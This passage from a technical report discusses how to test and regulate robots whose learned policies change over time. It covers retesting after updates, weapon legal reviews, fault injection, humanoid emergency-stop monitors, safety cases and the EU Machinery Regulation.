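The advantages are that the checks take place before the new behaviour reaches anyone and that the maker has to set the pass mark before seeing the results. Otherwise, a company that has spent six months on an update and finds three drops in 300 lifts will be tempted to decide that three is acceptable.

Specifying how much a policy may change is harder. Limiting how much its weights change is of little use, because a small change across millions of weights can alter what the robot does near a person, while a large one may alter nothing important. It is better to limit how much its behaviour changes, for example by running the old and new versions in the same scenes and comparing their movements.

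The comparison must also be with the version that passed the original assessment. Suppose the robot passes people at a distance of 50 centimetres in January, and the rule allows each weekly update to bring it 2 centimetres closer than the last. Every update could satisfy the rule, and the robot would still be touching people by the end of June.

Changes that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Suppose a faster version of the robot weighs 60 kg, drives at 1.5 m/s and must stop within 0.7 metres. When empty on a level floor, it brakes at 2 m/s² and stops in 0.56 metres. The maker approves 12 kg loads after testing them on a level floor, where the robot stops in 0.68 metres. The maker also approves gentle ramps after testing the robot empty on one, where it stops in 0.63 metres. But with the load on the ramp, braking falls to about 1.47 m/s² and the robot needs 0.77 metres to stop.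 Testers therefore have to check the complete updated robot as well as each change.

A plan works best for a machine with a defined purpose. "The robot may learn to carry more types of box" restricts what it can learn, while "the robot may learn any household task" rules out very little. Even a good plan describes only the changes the maker intends. If the robot also learns to reach across people as a side effect of a permitted change, only the checks can detect it, and they have the same limits as other tests of a frozen policy.

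### Robots that check their own adaptations

Some robots have to adapt while they work and cannot wait for the maker to approve every change. RoboSAPIENS, a research project funded by the European Union, puts the approval step inside the robot. It extends MAPE-K, a standard design for self-adapting software with four steps (monitor, analyse, plan and execute) and a shared store of knowledge. The extended design, MAPLE-K, adds a step called Legitimate before execution.

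Suppose somebody leaves a pallet in the box-carrying robot's usual aisle. The robot's sensors record the pallet (monitor), and its software works out that the usual route is blocked (analyse) and proposes a detour past the workbenches (plan). The Legitimate step then checks the detour against the safety requirements, including the distance to anyone at the benches. The robot takes the detour (execute) only if the detour passes this check.

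*Human-in-the-Loop Uncertainty Analysis in Self-Adaptive Robots Using LLMs* (2026) reports that the RoboSAPIENS project has access to four real robots. One of the project's use cases is a fleet of mobile robots, in which one planner chooses routes on a map and another keeps adjusting each robot's path around moving obstacles. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a mobile robot from the Spanish company PAL Robotics, which at that point had only planned to equip it with the full loop. RoboSAPIENS has therefore provided methods so far, but little evidence about how safe such robots are in daily use.

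A robot first has to detect that it needs to adapt. *Out of Distribution Detection in Self-adaptive Robots with AI-powered Digital Twins* (2025) uses a digital twin, a software model that runs alongside the real robot, to identify situations unfamiliar to the robot. The paper tests this method on two industrial robots. A detector like this could also make the robot slow down or stop, which is usually safer than adapting immediately.

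The Legitimate step is only as good as its tests. *UAMTERS* (2026) notes that most research on testing such robots focuses on generating test cases, and much less measures how good the resulting tests are. It proposes mutation analysis, in which engineers plant faults in the software and count how many the tests detect. If the tests detect 85 of 100 planted faults, the engineers can add tests for the other 15. They still won't know whether the tests would detect faults that nobody thought to plant.

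People who know the robot's field usually have to supply the requirements, so the check misses anything they did not think to forbid. Software can approve a detour in a moment by comparing one path with a map, but a retrained policy may behave differently in every scene the robot meets, and testing it could take days. The robot should keep using the old policy during that time.

### Testing again after a change

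Repeating the tests is the simplest strategy to understand, and a robot's maker will need some version of it even if it also uses other strategies. The maker has to define what triggers a new test and what to repeat.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New weights | All tests of the policy, starting with scenes that earlier versions failed |
| New gripper or battery | The list of physical capabilities, the calculations based on it, and the tests of the policy |
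| Change to a fixed limit | Tests of the limit, and of every hazard it used to rule out |
| New kind of workplace or user | The hazard analysis, then tests in the new surroundings |
| A near miss | A search of similar scenes |

With ordinary software, engineers can often see which part of a program an update affects and repeat only the tests for that part. They cannot do this reliably with a neural network, because almost any behaviour could depend on the weights that changed. A guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems from the U.S. Department of Defense (2025) warns that it is hard to generalise from particular tests when a system changes rapidly and its models are complex and opaque. It recommends that testers join a project early in development.

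Testing time depends mostly on how many versions there are. A set of 3,000 clean runs takes 50 hours, so one robot can test a new version every week with time to spare. If 96 robots each learn separately, as machines in the largest fleet experiment could for a while, their 96 versions need 4,800 hours of testing a week, which would keep 29 extra robots busy day and night. Simulation reduces the time needed on real robots, but some real trials remain necessary.

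The timing of tests is just as important. If the box-carrying robot learns continuously and testers examine it every Monday, it can make 700 trips between tests with behaviour that nobody has checked. For 10,000 such robots, that is seven million trips. The maker can avoid this by letting the robots collect data all week but changing their policy only after the new version has passed the test. The robots then learn more slowly, but a robot that carries boxes probably doesn't need to learn faster.

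### Legal reviews of weapons that learn

Lawyers have considered retesting most carefully for weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977, requires member states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. States known to carry out these reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new if the modification changes its behaviour in a legally significant way. A weapon that learns in the field could therefore need another review each time learning changes its behaviour in such a way.

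To cover all later learning in a single review before deployment, reviewers would have to predict everything the weapon might meet in combat, how each experience would change it, and whether the changed behaviour would still be lawful. This is probably impossible except for weapons that can learn very little. Many legal scholars therefore favour repeated reviews during service.

Repeated reviews have an obvious legal problem, because Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful weapons from being used at all. If the weapon learns something unlawful in March and the next review is in June, the review comes too late. On one legal argument, field reviews are therefore lawful only if each one looks ahead to the next:

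behaviour today + everything the weapon could reasonably learn before the next review ⊆ behaviour that the review has covered and found lawful

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". A state can meet this condition by reviewing the weapon more often or by restricting what it can learn. The right balance depends on the legal risk. A weapon that can only learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving target needs review less often than one that could learn to fire when civilians are closer than the original review assumed.

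The argument distinguishes optimisation, in which the weapon gets better at a fixed goal without adding to the legal risk, from larger changes that need a new review. The distinction is sensible in principle but hard to apply to a trained policy. A weapon trained to hit more targets might do so partly by firing earlier, when its identification of the target is less certain. It would then score higher on the same goal while putting civilians in more danger, so the limit on legal risk has to come from something the training cannot change.

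The same condition is useful for civilian robots. The box-carrying robot might now pass people at 50 centimetres, after an assessment that covered distances down to 30. If learning can bring it at most 2 centimetres closer per week, the next test is due within ten weeks. If nobody can say how fast the distance might shrink, no interval between tests is short enough, and the robot should not learn in service without a fixed minimum distance.

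Reviewing weapons after they learn is also difficult in practice, because reviewers may not be able to reach a weapon during combat and each weapon in a large force might learn something different. One proposal is for weapons to report their own learning so that people can decide whether a review is due. This would help with simple measurements such as firing distance, but any change the software did not recognise as important would go unreported.

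### Directive 3000.09

The main U.S. policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires testing before deployment, including analysis of unanticipated behaviour. After the first round of operational tests, any further change to the system must undergo appropriate testing to check that it has not weakened critical safety features. The directive has no separate rule for changes that a weapon makes by learning.

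It describes a weapon by its operating states and by a matrix of which state can lead to which. For example, a weapon might search, track a target, ask its operator for approval and then fire. If an update adds a new state, testers may have to examine how the weapon behaves in that state. If the update lets the weapon go straight from tracking to firing, the matrix has changed, and the whole system may need new operational tests.

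This works well for software with clearly separate states, but a learned policy can change a great deal within one state, for instance by tracking different things, while the matrix stays the same. On a plain reading, the general rule about "any further changes" would still apply, because new weights are a change to the system, but somebody has to notice the change. The directive requires monitoring to identify when changes to a weapon's design or surroundings call for more tests, though it is debatable whether what a weapon has learned counts as part of its design.

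A weapon also needs new approval from senior officials, both before formal development and before fielding, if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the testing rules.

These rules come from the January 2023 version, which may no longer be current. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days and then a review every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A week later, in a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) raised concerns about the risks of a rapid update and asked what protections would apply if a revision compressed testing. An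 annual review could help the rules keep up with weapons that learn, as long as it doesn't shorten the tests.

The directive does not cover unarmed machines, so a robot that carries boxes for the army falls outside it.

### Matching the strategy to the robot

For an industrial arm or the box-carrying robot, the maker should freeze the policy, agree a change plan, and repeat the tests before each update. This suits these robots because they have few versions, their permitted tasks are easy to describe, and they don't need to learn between updates. A fleet can work the same way if its robots send their data to a central learner and all receive the same tested version. Letting each robot learn separately makes testing far more expensive and gains little for most jobs.

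A mobile robot that must find its way around new obstacles needs something like the RoboSAPIENS check, because it cannot wait a week for approval to take a detour. Such a check is reasonable for changes of route or speed that software can quickly compare with clear requirements, but the robot should not be able to approve its own retrained policy.

Worst-case retraining is most valuable when the maker will lose control of the training, as with a household robot that owners can teach or a policy that anyone can download. The maker cannot hold these users to a change plan and may never learn that they have changed the robot. But before the sale, it can find out what an owner could teach the robot in an afternoon and add fixed limits to prevent the worst behaviour.

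None of these strategies can currently cover a generalist household robot that keeps learning by itself. There are too many possible harms to retrain the robot towards each one, its purpose is too broad for a change plan to restrict much, and its tests would have to restart before they finished. The problem becomes manageable if the maker releases the robot with a frozen policy and a limited set of tasks, then tests and adds more tasks over time.

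## What does a test of the whole system look like in practice?

A robot's policy, fixed limits and updates can each pass their own tests, yet the robot can still hurt someone because of how these parts interact. A whole-system test therefore examines the robot, its software and its safety devices together with the people and workplace around it.

### Why parts that pass separately can fail together

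Delay is the best-measured cause of failure. *VLALagBench* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) took three vision-language-action models that rarely failed when objects stood still and tested them in simulation on moving objects, then added delays between the camera image and the robot's response. With objects moving at 0.1 m/s, a 100-millisecond delay cut success on one task from 71.5% to 40.5%, and on another from 86.5% to 74%.

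Separate tests of the policy and the computer could easily miss this. In a static scene, a slow policy takes longer but still finishes. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier performance study that treats ten decisions per second, or one every 100 milliseconds, as acceptable, so the computer might pass too.

The policy acts on old images. If the robot carries out H actions from each chunk, and calculating the next chunk takes as long as L actions, the average age of the image behind an action is

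(H − 1)/2 + L

measured in actions. With five actions of 50 milliseconds each and a delay of 100 milliseconds, this comes to four actions, or 0.2 seconds. An object at 0.1 m/s moves 2 centimetres in that time, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s moves 32. The robot may also pause while it waits for the next chunk, which disrupts tasks that need continuous motion. Calculating during the movement removes the pauses, but the computer then has to run the policy more often.

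Small changes in timing can affect how well a robot performs. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a policy that moved smoothly with a total delay of about 40 milliseconds. When the team raised the calculation time alone from 5 to 60 milliseconds, the robot became jittery and performed much worse. A policy can also be too fast for the low-level controller. In *TempoVLA* (2026), a policy set to work fast commanded larger steps than the controller could complete in time, which led to overshoot.

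Safety devices also depend on assumptions about behaviour. Suppose engineers set the box-carrying robot's scanner to trigger a stop when somebody is 0.88 metres away, the separation needed at 0.5 m/s. They assume the robot drives with its arm folded, because it always has. After new training, the policy stretches out the arm on the way to a shelf, which saves a few seconds. The arm reaches 0.9 metres, so the gripper can touch somebody before the scanner triggers. The scanner, brakes and speed limiter still pass their tests, and the policy scores better than before.

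People can misread a robot too. *Thinking in Text and Images* (2026) describes a planner that needs about 10 seconds before the robot starts to move, and describes this delay as a limitation around people. A worker who gives such a robot an instruction and sees nothing happen may lean in to check it just as it starts moving. An engineer who knows about the delay would not make this mistake, so testers need to include staff who did not build the robot.

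### From simulation to daily use

For the box-carrying robot, a whole-system test needs the real body with its heaviest load, the exact policy version that will ship, and the safety devices with their final wiring. It also needs the real benches and floor, the people who will work there, and a network carrying its usual traffic. Testers should also interrupt an update halfway and check that the robot will not start with a new policy and old settings.

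The first test of the whole system should not take place around workers, so testers usually start in simulation and add real parts in stages. A programme for the example robot might look like this.

| Stage | What testers vary | Faults they inject | What stops the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Layouts, loads, floor grip, people's paths | Late images, locked joints, dropped boxes | A collision that the limits should have prevented |
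| Real controller, simulated body | Computer load, network traffic, software versions | Lost messages, frozen readings, a restart in mid-task | A stop command later than the calculation allows |
| Guarded test cell | Real loads, ramps, positions of dummies | An unplugged scanner, a power cut, a weak grip | A safety device that fails, or two drops in a row |
| Supervised trial | Staff, shifts, bench layouts | Announced drills, such as a blocked aisle | Any injury, or contact that only the supervisor prevented |
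| Monitoring in use | Nothing on purpose | A test stop at the start of each shift | A serious near miss, or an unexplained rise in stops |

After a problem halts testing, the team should return to the earliest stage that could have revealed it. Before each new stage, testers should also write down what they expect. If the simulated robot stops within 0.16 metres and the real one needs 0.25, they should find out why. Even if 0.25 metres is acceptable, the simulator may be wrong about other things too.

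### Fault injection

Fault injection means causing a fault on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. *Failing Gracefully* (Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 kinds of fault for household robots, including loose joints, drifting sensors, weak grips and falling battery voltage. Some start suddenly and others develop gradually. The team's simulator, FailBench, implements only some of them so far. It records the contacts and forces that follow a fault, because a robot that fails its task in an empty corner does less harm than one that drops a pan on a child.

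Nguyen and colleagues also propose a measure of how bad a failure would be at a given moment:

impact = sum of (probability of a harmful interaction, given a failure × its severity)

The sum covers everything near the robot, and counts the robot's body, the object it carries and that object's contents separately. A robot that carries a bottle of hot water close to somebody has a high score even if nothing has gone wrong yet. It can lower the score by holding the bottle on its other side, without detecting a fault first.

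The duration of a fault also matters. *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* (2026) describes tests in which a joint was temporarily locked. The longer the lock lasted, the less often the policy completed its task afterwards, even though the robot was working normally again. The fault had moved the robot into positions far from its usual path. Testers should therefore keep observing the robot after a fault clears.

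When a complete robot fails, it can be hard to tell which part caused the failure. *Alpha* (2026) is a system for testing simulated robot arms directed by language models. It injects faults into perception, motors, joint commands and message formats without changing the robot's controller. If a delayed image and a slipping motor cause different patterns of failure, engineers can use those patterns to diagnose later accidents.

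### SASSI

Testers can use a safety analysis to choose which situations to simulate. Lesage and Alexander (2021), in *SASSI*, developed a method for this using a factory cell in which an arm moves metal parts between an operator's bench and a spot welder. The real cell has a cage, but the simulated one had a presence sensor instead, which stopped the arm when somebody entered.

Lesage and Alexander began with STPA, which looks for commands that are unsafe in a particular context. For the simulation, they used three hazards: breaking a region's speed limit, moving too fast near somebody, and colliding. They also used two unsafe control actions: moving while something obstructed the cell, and stopping before reaching the target position.

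They turned each of these into a formula with a value from 0, when the event was far from happening, to 1, when it happened. For "too fast near somebody", the formula takes the smaller of a value for speed and a value for closeness, because both conditions must hold at once. Each simulated run then received a score:

score = 10 × (sum of the hazard values) + (sum of the unsafe-action values)

Search programs used the score to choose new positions for the arm and operator, and to decide whether to restrict the arm's speed.

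Six search methods each tried 1,000 configurations, which took about five hours per method on a laptop. The guided searches did no better than random choice. Every method triggered all five events and covered about 55% of the possible combinations of two conditions. This is probably due more to the cell than to guided search, because accidents were so common that any method could find them.

The runs were more useful for checking the safety analysis. Lesage and Alexander had expected an unsafe control action to accompany every hazard, but some hazards occurred without one, such as when the operator collided with an arm that wasn't moving. The analysis had missed these collisions because its diagram did not treat the operator's movements as control actions. The simulation also showed that the arm could reach out of the cell and hit an operator who had never entered it, and the presence sensor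 could not have helped because it only covered the inside.

The simulated operator stayed in one place during each run, and any touch, however gentle, counted as a collision, so some of the accidents may be unrealistic. But the arm's reach beyond the cell is a real design problem that a test of the sensor alone would not have found.

### How many safe runs does a walking robot need?

*On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (Weng, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to map the conditions in which a legged robot stays upright. The method starts with a broad set of conditions, such as every combination of current and requested walking speed. A program picks a condition at random and simulates the robot for up to 10 seconds. If the robot falls, the program removes that condition and any others known to lead to it, then tests nearby conditions. If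 a safe run reaches conditions outside the set, the program adds them.

The search ended after N runs in a row without a fall or any change to the set, where

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

ε is the highest acceptable failure rate and β is the chance of wrongly accepting the set. For a maximum failure rate of 2% and 99.9% confidence, N is 342. The earlier rule of 3/n comes from the same calculation with 95% confidence. In 15 searches with one controller for the humanoid Digit, the program needed an average of 619 runs, of which 116 ended in a fall or failed to start properly.

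The maps had surprising shapes. One simulated robot withstood a push from behind combined with a 25-newton push from its left in 100 trials, but fell in 5 of 10 when the sideways push came from its right. It tended to drift to one side as it walked, by less than 5 centimetres in 10 seconds, and this seemed to affect which pushes it could withstand. Another controller stayed upright when its speed command changed slowly or very quickly but fell at frequencies in between, so testing only the two extremes would have missed the failures.

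All these tests were in simulation, although Weng and colleagues mention a similar weakness in the real Digit. Moving its joystick back and forth frequently could make it fall, until a firmware update seemed to fix the problem. The method also requires much more testing as testers add conditions. A failure rate of 2% would be far too high for a heavy robot that walks among people all day.

### Testing the real controller with a simulated body

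In the second stage, engineers run the policy on the robot's own computer, connect the real safety controller and network, and use a simulator to supply the sensor readings and respond to the motor commands. This stage is good for finding timing problems, which a simulator can hide if it pauses while the policy calculates, since a real robot keeps moving during that time.

Suppose the example robot's safety devices react within 0.2 seconds on a quiet network, but need 0.36 seconds when a dozen robots are uploading video. When the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, the separation it needs from a walking person grows from 0.88 to 1.22 metres. In the test, the robot hits a person even though no part has failed, but the person is simulated, so no one is hurt. However, this stage cannot reveal worn brakes or a scanner that fails to detect black trousers, because the brakes and scanner are still simulated.

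### The guarded test cell

A guarded cell lets testers use the real robot while keeping people out of its reach. Weng's team tested the legged robot Digit this way in *Towards Standardized Disturbance Rejection Testing of Legged Robot Locomotion with Linear Impactor* (2023). They hit it with a 6.4 kg ram driven by compressed air, a type of machine also used in injury research. Its impacts are easier to repeat exactly than the shoves and hockey-stick pokes researchers had often used.

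A slack tether to an overhead rail kept Digit from hitting the floor, and foam protected its sensors. The team raised the air pressure in steps and stopped testing a controller after two falls in a row. Across three controllers, the robot took 36 impacts. The strongest one it withstood was 26.4 kg·m/s, about the momentum of an Olympic boxer's straight punch.

Harder impacts did not always have worse results. With its manufacturer's controller, Digit fell after an impact at 3.89 m/s but recovered from one at 4.23 m/s, so testers cannot assume that a robot which recovers from a strong impact will recover from every weaker one. With another controller, it recovered at 3.214 m/s and fell at 3.216 m/s. The timing of Digit's steps and other small differences may matter, but 36 impacts are too few to separate these causes.

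ASTM International, a standards organisation, began work on a push test for legged robots in June 2023. The test was still in development when Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, used results from pendulum impacts on a four-legged Unitree Go2. They wanted to learn more from a small number of real trials. For each possible value of the robot's true average performance, they place an imaginary bet that the value is wrong, using many simulators to choose the stake. They rule out the value when the winnings reach 20 times the starting sum.

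Only real trials settle the bets, so the 95% guarantee holds even if the simulator is bad, though the range of remaining values may be wider. Across several kinds of test, the ranges were on average 52% narrower than those from the comparison methods. The reduction was 32% with up to 30 trials and only 10% with up to 10, so the method is more useful for a moderate test programme than for a handful of expensive crashes.

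Testers in a guarded cell should also check what the robot does after a stop. Gao and colleagues point out that a robot that has reached a safe state may still be unable to finish its task, and that it needs fresh observations before it reuses an old plan. If somebody moves the box during an emergency stop, for example, the robot should not restart by closing its gripper where the box used to be.

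### Can a humanoid be stopped safely?

*CAPABLE* (2026) describes halting the robot as the standard response to a detected fault. This usually works for a fixed arm, but cutting a humanoid's power makes it fall, and freezing its joints in mid-stride may also topple it.

A team from Carnegie Mellon University and Siemens studied this problem in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026). Their emergency stop leaves the power on and starts a fallback controller, which brings the robot to a stable standing posture. This can also go wrong when people or obstacles are close by, the floor is slippery or uneven, or the robot is holding an object (*Knowing Their Limits*, Carnegie Mellon University Robotics Institute). The robot has to move its arms to reach the final posture, and somebody may be standing in the way.

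Sun and colleagues define the stoppability of a state x as

V(x) = probability that the robot reaches the standing posture in time, without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint forced past its limit, if the stop begins in x

A state counts as stoppable if V(x) is at least a chosen threshold. The team trained a neural network called PRISM to estimate V while the robot works. PRISM can warn an operator or trigger the stop, but it has to do so while the robot is still in a stoppable state, because a later stop may cause the accident it was meant to prevent.

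Most moments in ordinary work are stoppable, so choosing training examples evenly would waste many simulations on easy cases. PRISM's training works in rounds:

1. Record the robot as it performs its task.
2. Start a simulated emergency stop from selected moments and label each one safe or unsafe.
3. Train the network on the labels.
4. Find the states where its predictions are worst.
5. Record new runs, select many moments near those states and a few elsewhere, and repeat.

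In simulation, the network recognised 70.0% of unstoppable states after the initial training and 87.9% after 17 more rounds, which used 54 recorded runs and 7,339 labels. Sampling evenly from 54 runs did slightly better, at 89.2%, but needed 12,564 labels. The careful sampling reduced the labelling work by about 40% but did not make the final monitor more accurate.

The real-world test used a Unitree G1, a humanoid a little over 1.2 metres tall, which took an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. On five recorded runs not used in training, PRISM recognised 94.1% of unstoppable states but also classed 30% of stoppable states as unstoppable. Sampling evenly gave 93.3% and about 23%, so PRISM missed slightly fewer dangerous states but raised more false alarms.

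The team recorded the states behind these figures on the real robot, but the safe and unsafe labels appear to come from simulated stops that started in those states. The results therefore show that PRISM can handle real sensor data, but not how often a real G1 would fall. In the simulated tests, most unsafe stops happened when the robot's arms hit something while its legs stood still. The danger was highest when the robot picked up or put down the object and low while it walked, so the study provides more evidence about collisions near a conveyor than about falls.

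The monitor also did worse in simulations with unusually high floor friction, where the share of unstoppable states it recognised fell from 88.8% to 74.7%. The robot's feet could no longer slip slightly, so a sudden stop tipped it over the edges of its feet. A customer who lays rubber mats for safety could therefore make the monitor less reliable.

The team raised recognition of unstoppable states to 99.4% in simulation by changing the threshold, but PRISM then misclassified 38% of the stoppable ones. Sun and colleagues argue that accuracy above 99% meets the requirements of SIL 2, an industrial safety level. Their argument isn't convincing, because accuracy on simulated states doesn't show how often the complete stopping system will fail in an hour of work. Three of the paper's authors were later more cautious in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding,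 Cui and colleagues, 2026), which says a learned monitor cannot by itself supply the evidence needed for certification.

Ding and colleagues examined the rest of the stopping system. They put a G1 in a workspace of 3 by 1.5 metres with a light curtain across the open side. When someone crosses the curtain, a safety controller sends the robot a wireless stop command, and each step adds some delay.

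| Link | Time |
|---|---|
| Light curtain | 11 ms |
| Safety input | 4–10 ms |
| Safety controller | 15–40 ms |
| Wireless message | 30–39 ms normally, up to 192 ms before a timeout |
| Reception on the robot | 5–20 ms |
| Robot comes to a stable stop | 300–1,000 ms |

The paper gives a worst case of about 1.1 seconds, but this seems to include only the normal wireless delay. With the full timeout, the total is nearly 1.3 seconds, during which a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2 metres. The curtain would probably have to stand well outside such a small workspace, and even further away if the robot can walk towards it.

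The robot's own stop takes the most time and is the hardest part to certify. If a stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to place that foot before it can stand still, and stopping too abruptly may make it fall. In a conventional machine, two monitored switches would cut the power instead. Siemens calculates about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours for such a pair, but nobody has a comparable figure for the G1's balancing policy.

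Ding and colleagues cut communication in four ways, three times each, for instance by disconnecting an antenna. The robot came to a stable stand within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds in all 12 trials. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of about one in five. They also planned trials with people crossing the curtain while the robot walks, picks up or drops an object. They leave the reliability and stopping-distance results to future work, so the most important whole-system tests of this cell are still missing.

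### Supervised trials and monitoring in use

In a supervised trial, the robot does its real job with trained staff nearby and somebody ready to stop it. That person can notice odd behaviour but is too slow to be the main protection. If a supervisor needs two seconds to recognise a problem and press the stop button, a robot moving at 0.5 m/s travels another metre. Gao and colleagues argue more generally that if human help may arrive too late, the robot needs a safe way to wait for it.

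False alarms are another reason to test with ordinary staff. If PRISM warned an operator in 30% of harmless states, the operator would probably start to ignore the warnings. An engineer who watches for one afternoon may never reach that point, so the trial should last long enough for people to get bored.

Once the robot is in regular use, its safety devices can provide an early warning. Suppose the example robot's scanner triggers three stops a day, and after an update it triggers twelve. The updated policy probably takes the robot closer to people, even though it still delivers its boxes and the fixed limits have kept anyone from being hurt. The maker should return the fleet to the previous version and search similar scenes before trying the update again.

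### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated place. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. It should also state its assumptions, so that people know when the argument no longer applies.

For the box-carrying robot, the main claim might be that the risk of serious injury in the room is acceptably low with policy version 12, boxes of up to 8 kg and trained staff. The following claims could support it.

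| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The robot never exceeds 0.5 m/s | Tests of a separate limiter with a program that always commands full speed | An update that can change the limiter |
| It stops before its base or arm reaches a walking person | A separation calculation, and measured delays with a full load and a busy network | A wet floor, or an arm stretched further than the calculation assumes |
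| Its arm stays 0.3 metres from people at benches | 3,000 random simulated trips, a search for violations, and real trials of the worst scenes | A new bench layout, or contact that the simulator cannot represent |
| Falling boxes do not injure anyone | Raised shelf edges, and attempts to train a copy to push boxes off | A shelf without an edge |
| Updates do not weaken these claims | A frozen policy, an agreed change plan, and repeated tests | A robot that runs an untested version |

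The claims support one another. Search and random trials can never prove that the arm will always keep its distance, but the speed limiter reduces the harm if the robot drives into somebody. The limiter doesn't protect people from a box that falls from a high shelf, so that risk needs a separate claim. Retesting as the policy changes keeps the third claim up to date, so that the case still describes the current robot.

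Writing the argument down also makes gaps easier to find. The table doesn't cover a worker who reaches in because the robot has paused, for example. The team therefore needs either another claim, supported by evidence from the supervised trial, or a light that shows when the robot is about to move.

The main weakness is that the maker, who wants the robot to pass, usually writes the case. A team can collect a thousand pages of successful trials and leave out the one situation that worries its engineers. Someone independent should therefore try to disprove each claim, with access to the failed tests as well as the successful ones.

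### Are whole-system tests worth the cost?

Component tests take much less time than tests of the whole system. The 3,000 runs for the speed limiter take 50 hours and don't have to be repeated after a policy update. A trial in the guarded cell might take ten minutes, because two people have to reset the boxes, move a dummy and inspect the robot. At that rate, 3,000 trials would take 500 hours, and the team may have to repeat many of them after the next update.

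Testing time grows quickly when faults are combined. Nguyen and colleagues list 19 faults. Testing each one ten times in each of six phases of a task takes 1,140 trials, or 190 hours. Testing every pair of faults in the same way takes 10,260 trials, or 1,710 hours.

Real tests therefore tend to be small. ASTM International's *Standard Test Methods For Response Robots* (2021) specifies at least ten fault-free repetitions to support 80% reliability with 80% confidence. That is reasonable for testing whether a rescue robot can cross rubble, but it would be a poor basis for trusting a robot not to crush someone's hand.

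Makers should use component tests to measure how reliable each part is, and reserve whole-system trials for checking the connections between parts. For the example robot, that means measuring the full delay between a person appearing and the wheels stopping, checking the arm's position whenever the scanner triggers, and watching new staff work beside the robot. A few dozen such trials can reveal a wrong assumption that thousands of scanner tests would miss. These trials cannot show that serious accidents are rare, so makers should not skip component tests to pay for an impressive demonstration.

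## What do product law and standards require?

From 20 January 2027, the box-carrying robot must comply with *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, if it is sold in the European Union. Makers assess most machines themselves, declare that the machines meet the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, and attach the CE mark. Annex III mainly sets out which hazards a maker must deal with, and it prescribes few particular tests. For robots that learn, its wording supports two quite different answers to how many worst-case tests the law requires.

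The regulation excludes machines specially designed for the military or police, and household appliances that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is probably excluded, but a household humanoid is harder to classify. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which fills gaps between more specific laws, lists a product's learning functions among the things to consider when judging its safety.

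### Two readings of Annex III

The maker starts with a risk assessment. This means determining the machine's limits, including its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, then identifying the hazards and reducing them. For a machine with self-evolving behaviour, the assessment must include hazards foreseeable at the time of sale as an "intended evolution" of that behaviour.

If the maker intends the box-carrying robot to learn quicker routes, it can foresee that the robot may pass closer to people, so the assessment should cover this hazard. The hazard of the robot reaching across a seated worker is harder to include, because nobody intended the robot to learn that. It isn't misuse either, because the regulation defines misuse by predictable human behaviour, and the people around this robot are using it correctly.

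Section 1.2.1 of Annex III, on control systems, includes two rules that do not refer to what the maker intended. The control system of a self-evolving machine must not cause it to act beyond its "defined task and movement space". Makers must also prevent the machine or its operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could lead to hazardous situations, including during a learning phase.

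On the design reading, the risk assessment governs everything else, and section 1.2.1 only adds technical duties for hazards the maker has already listed. Another general principle of Annex III gives this reading some support, because it limits the requirements to hazards that exist under the conditions the maker foresees or in foreseeable abnormal situations. On the capability reading, section 1.2.1 is a duty to achieve a result, so the robot must stay within its limits whatever it learns. The two readings lead to different test plans for the box-carrying robot.

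| Part of the plan | Design reading | Capability reading |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour to cover | Planned learning, such as new routes and types of box | Whatever training, updates or instructions could produce |
| Speed | Measure the trained policy on planned trips | Command full speed, and try to raise the limit by every available route |
| Movement space | Check that the robot stays on the marked floor during normal work | Use a program written to drive it off the marked floor |
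| New demonstrations | Test the kinds of demonstration that the manual describes | Train copies to cause harm, and test every new version before use |

For speed and space, the capability reading fits the text better. The general principle doesn't help the maker much, because collision is a foreseeable hazard for any robot that drives among people. Once collision is listed as a hazard, the rule about movement space applies, and it has no exception for unusual learning. The maker can also comply without predicting what the policy will learn, by fitting limits that the policy cannot change.

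The law is less clear about harm inside those limits. A robot that reaches across a worker may still be doing its defined task in its defined space. Whether the maker must prevent this depends on whether a network's weights count as "settings or rules". If they do, the maker must block any weight change that could be hazardous, which in practice means testing each version before the robot uses it. If the phrase covers only things like a speed setting, the policy may keep changing while the robot is in use.

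The wider meaning makes more sense, because a learned habit can hurt someone as easily as a changed setting can. It is also very demanding, since no set of tests can prove that a new policy will never lead to a hazardous situation. The regulation partly allows for this by requiring the maker to get as close as possible to a requirement's objective where the state of the art makes it impossible to meet.

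A maker can weaken the boundary by defining the task broadly, so the movement space would be the main limit on a generalist robot.

Owners who teach their robots could be making a "substantial modification". This is a physical or digital change that the maker did not foresee or plan, and that creates a hazard or increases a risk to the point where the machine needs, for example, a new protective device. A business that makes such a change takes on the maker's legal duties. Makers and customers therefore both have a reason to agree in advance on what a robot will learn, much as medical device makers do in their change plans. But the more learning a maker plans, the more hazards it has to include in its own risk assessment.

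### Which learned parts need an outside assessor?

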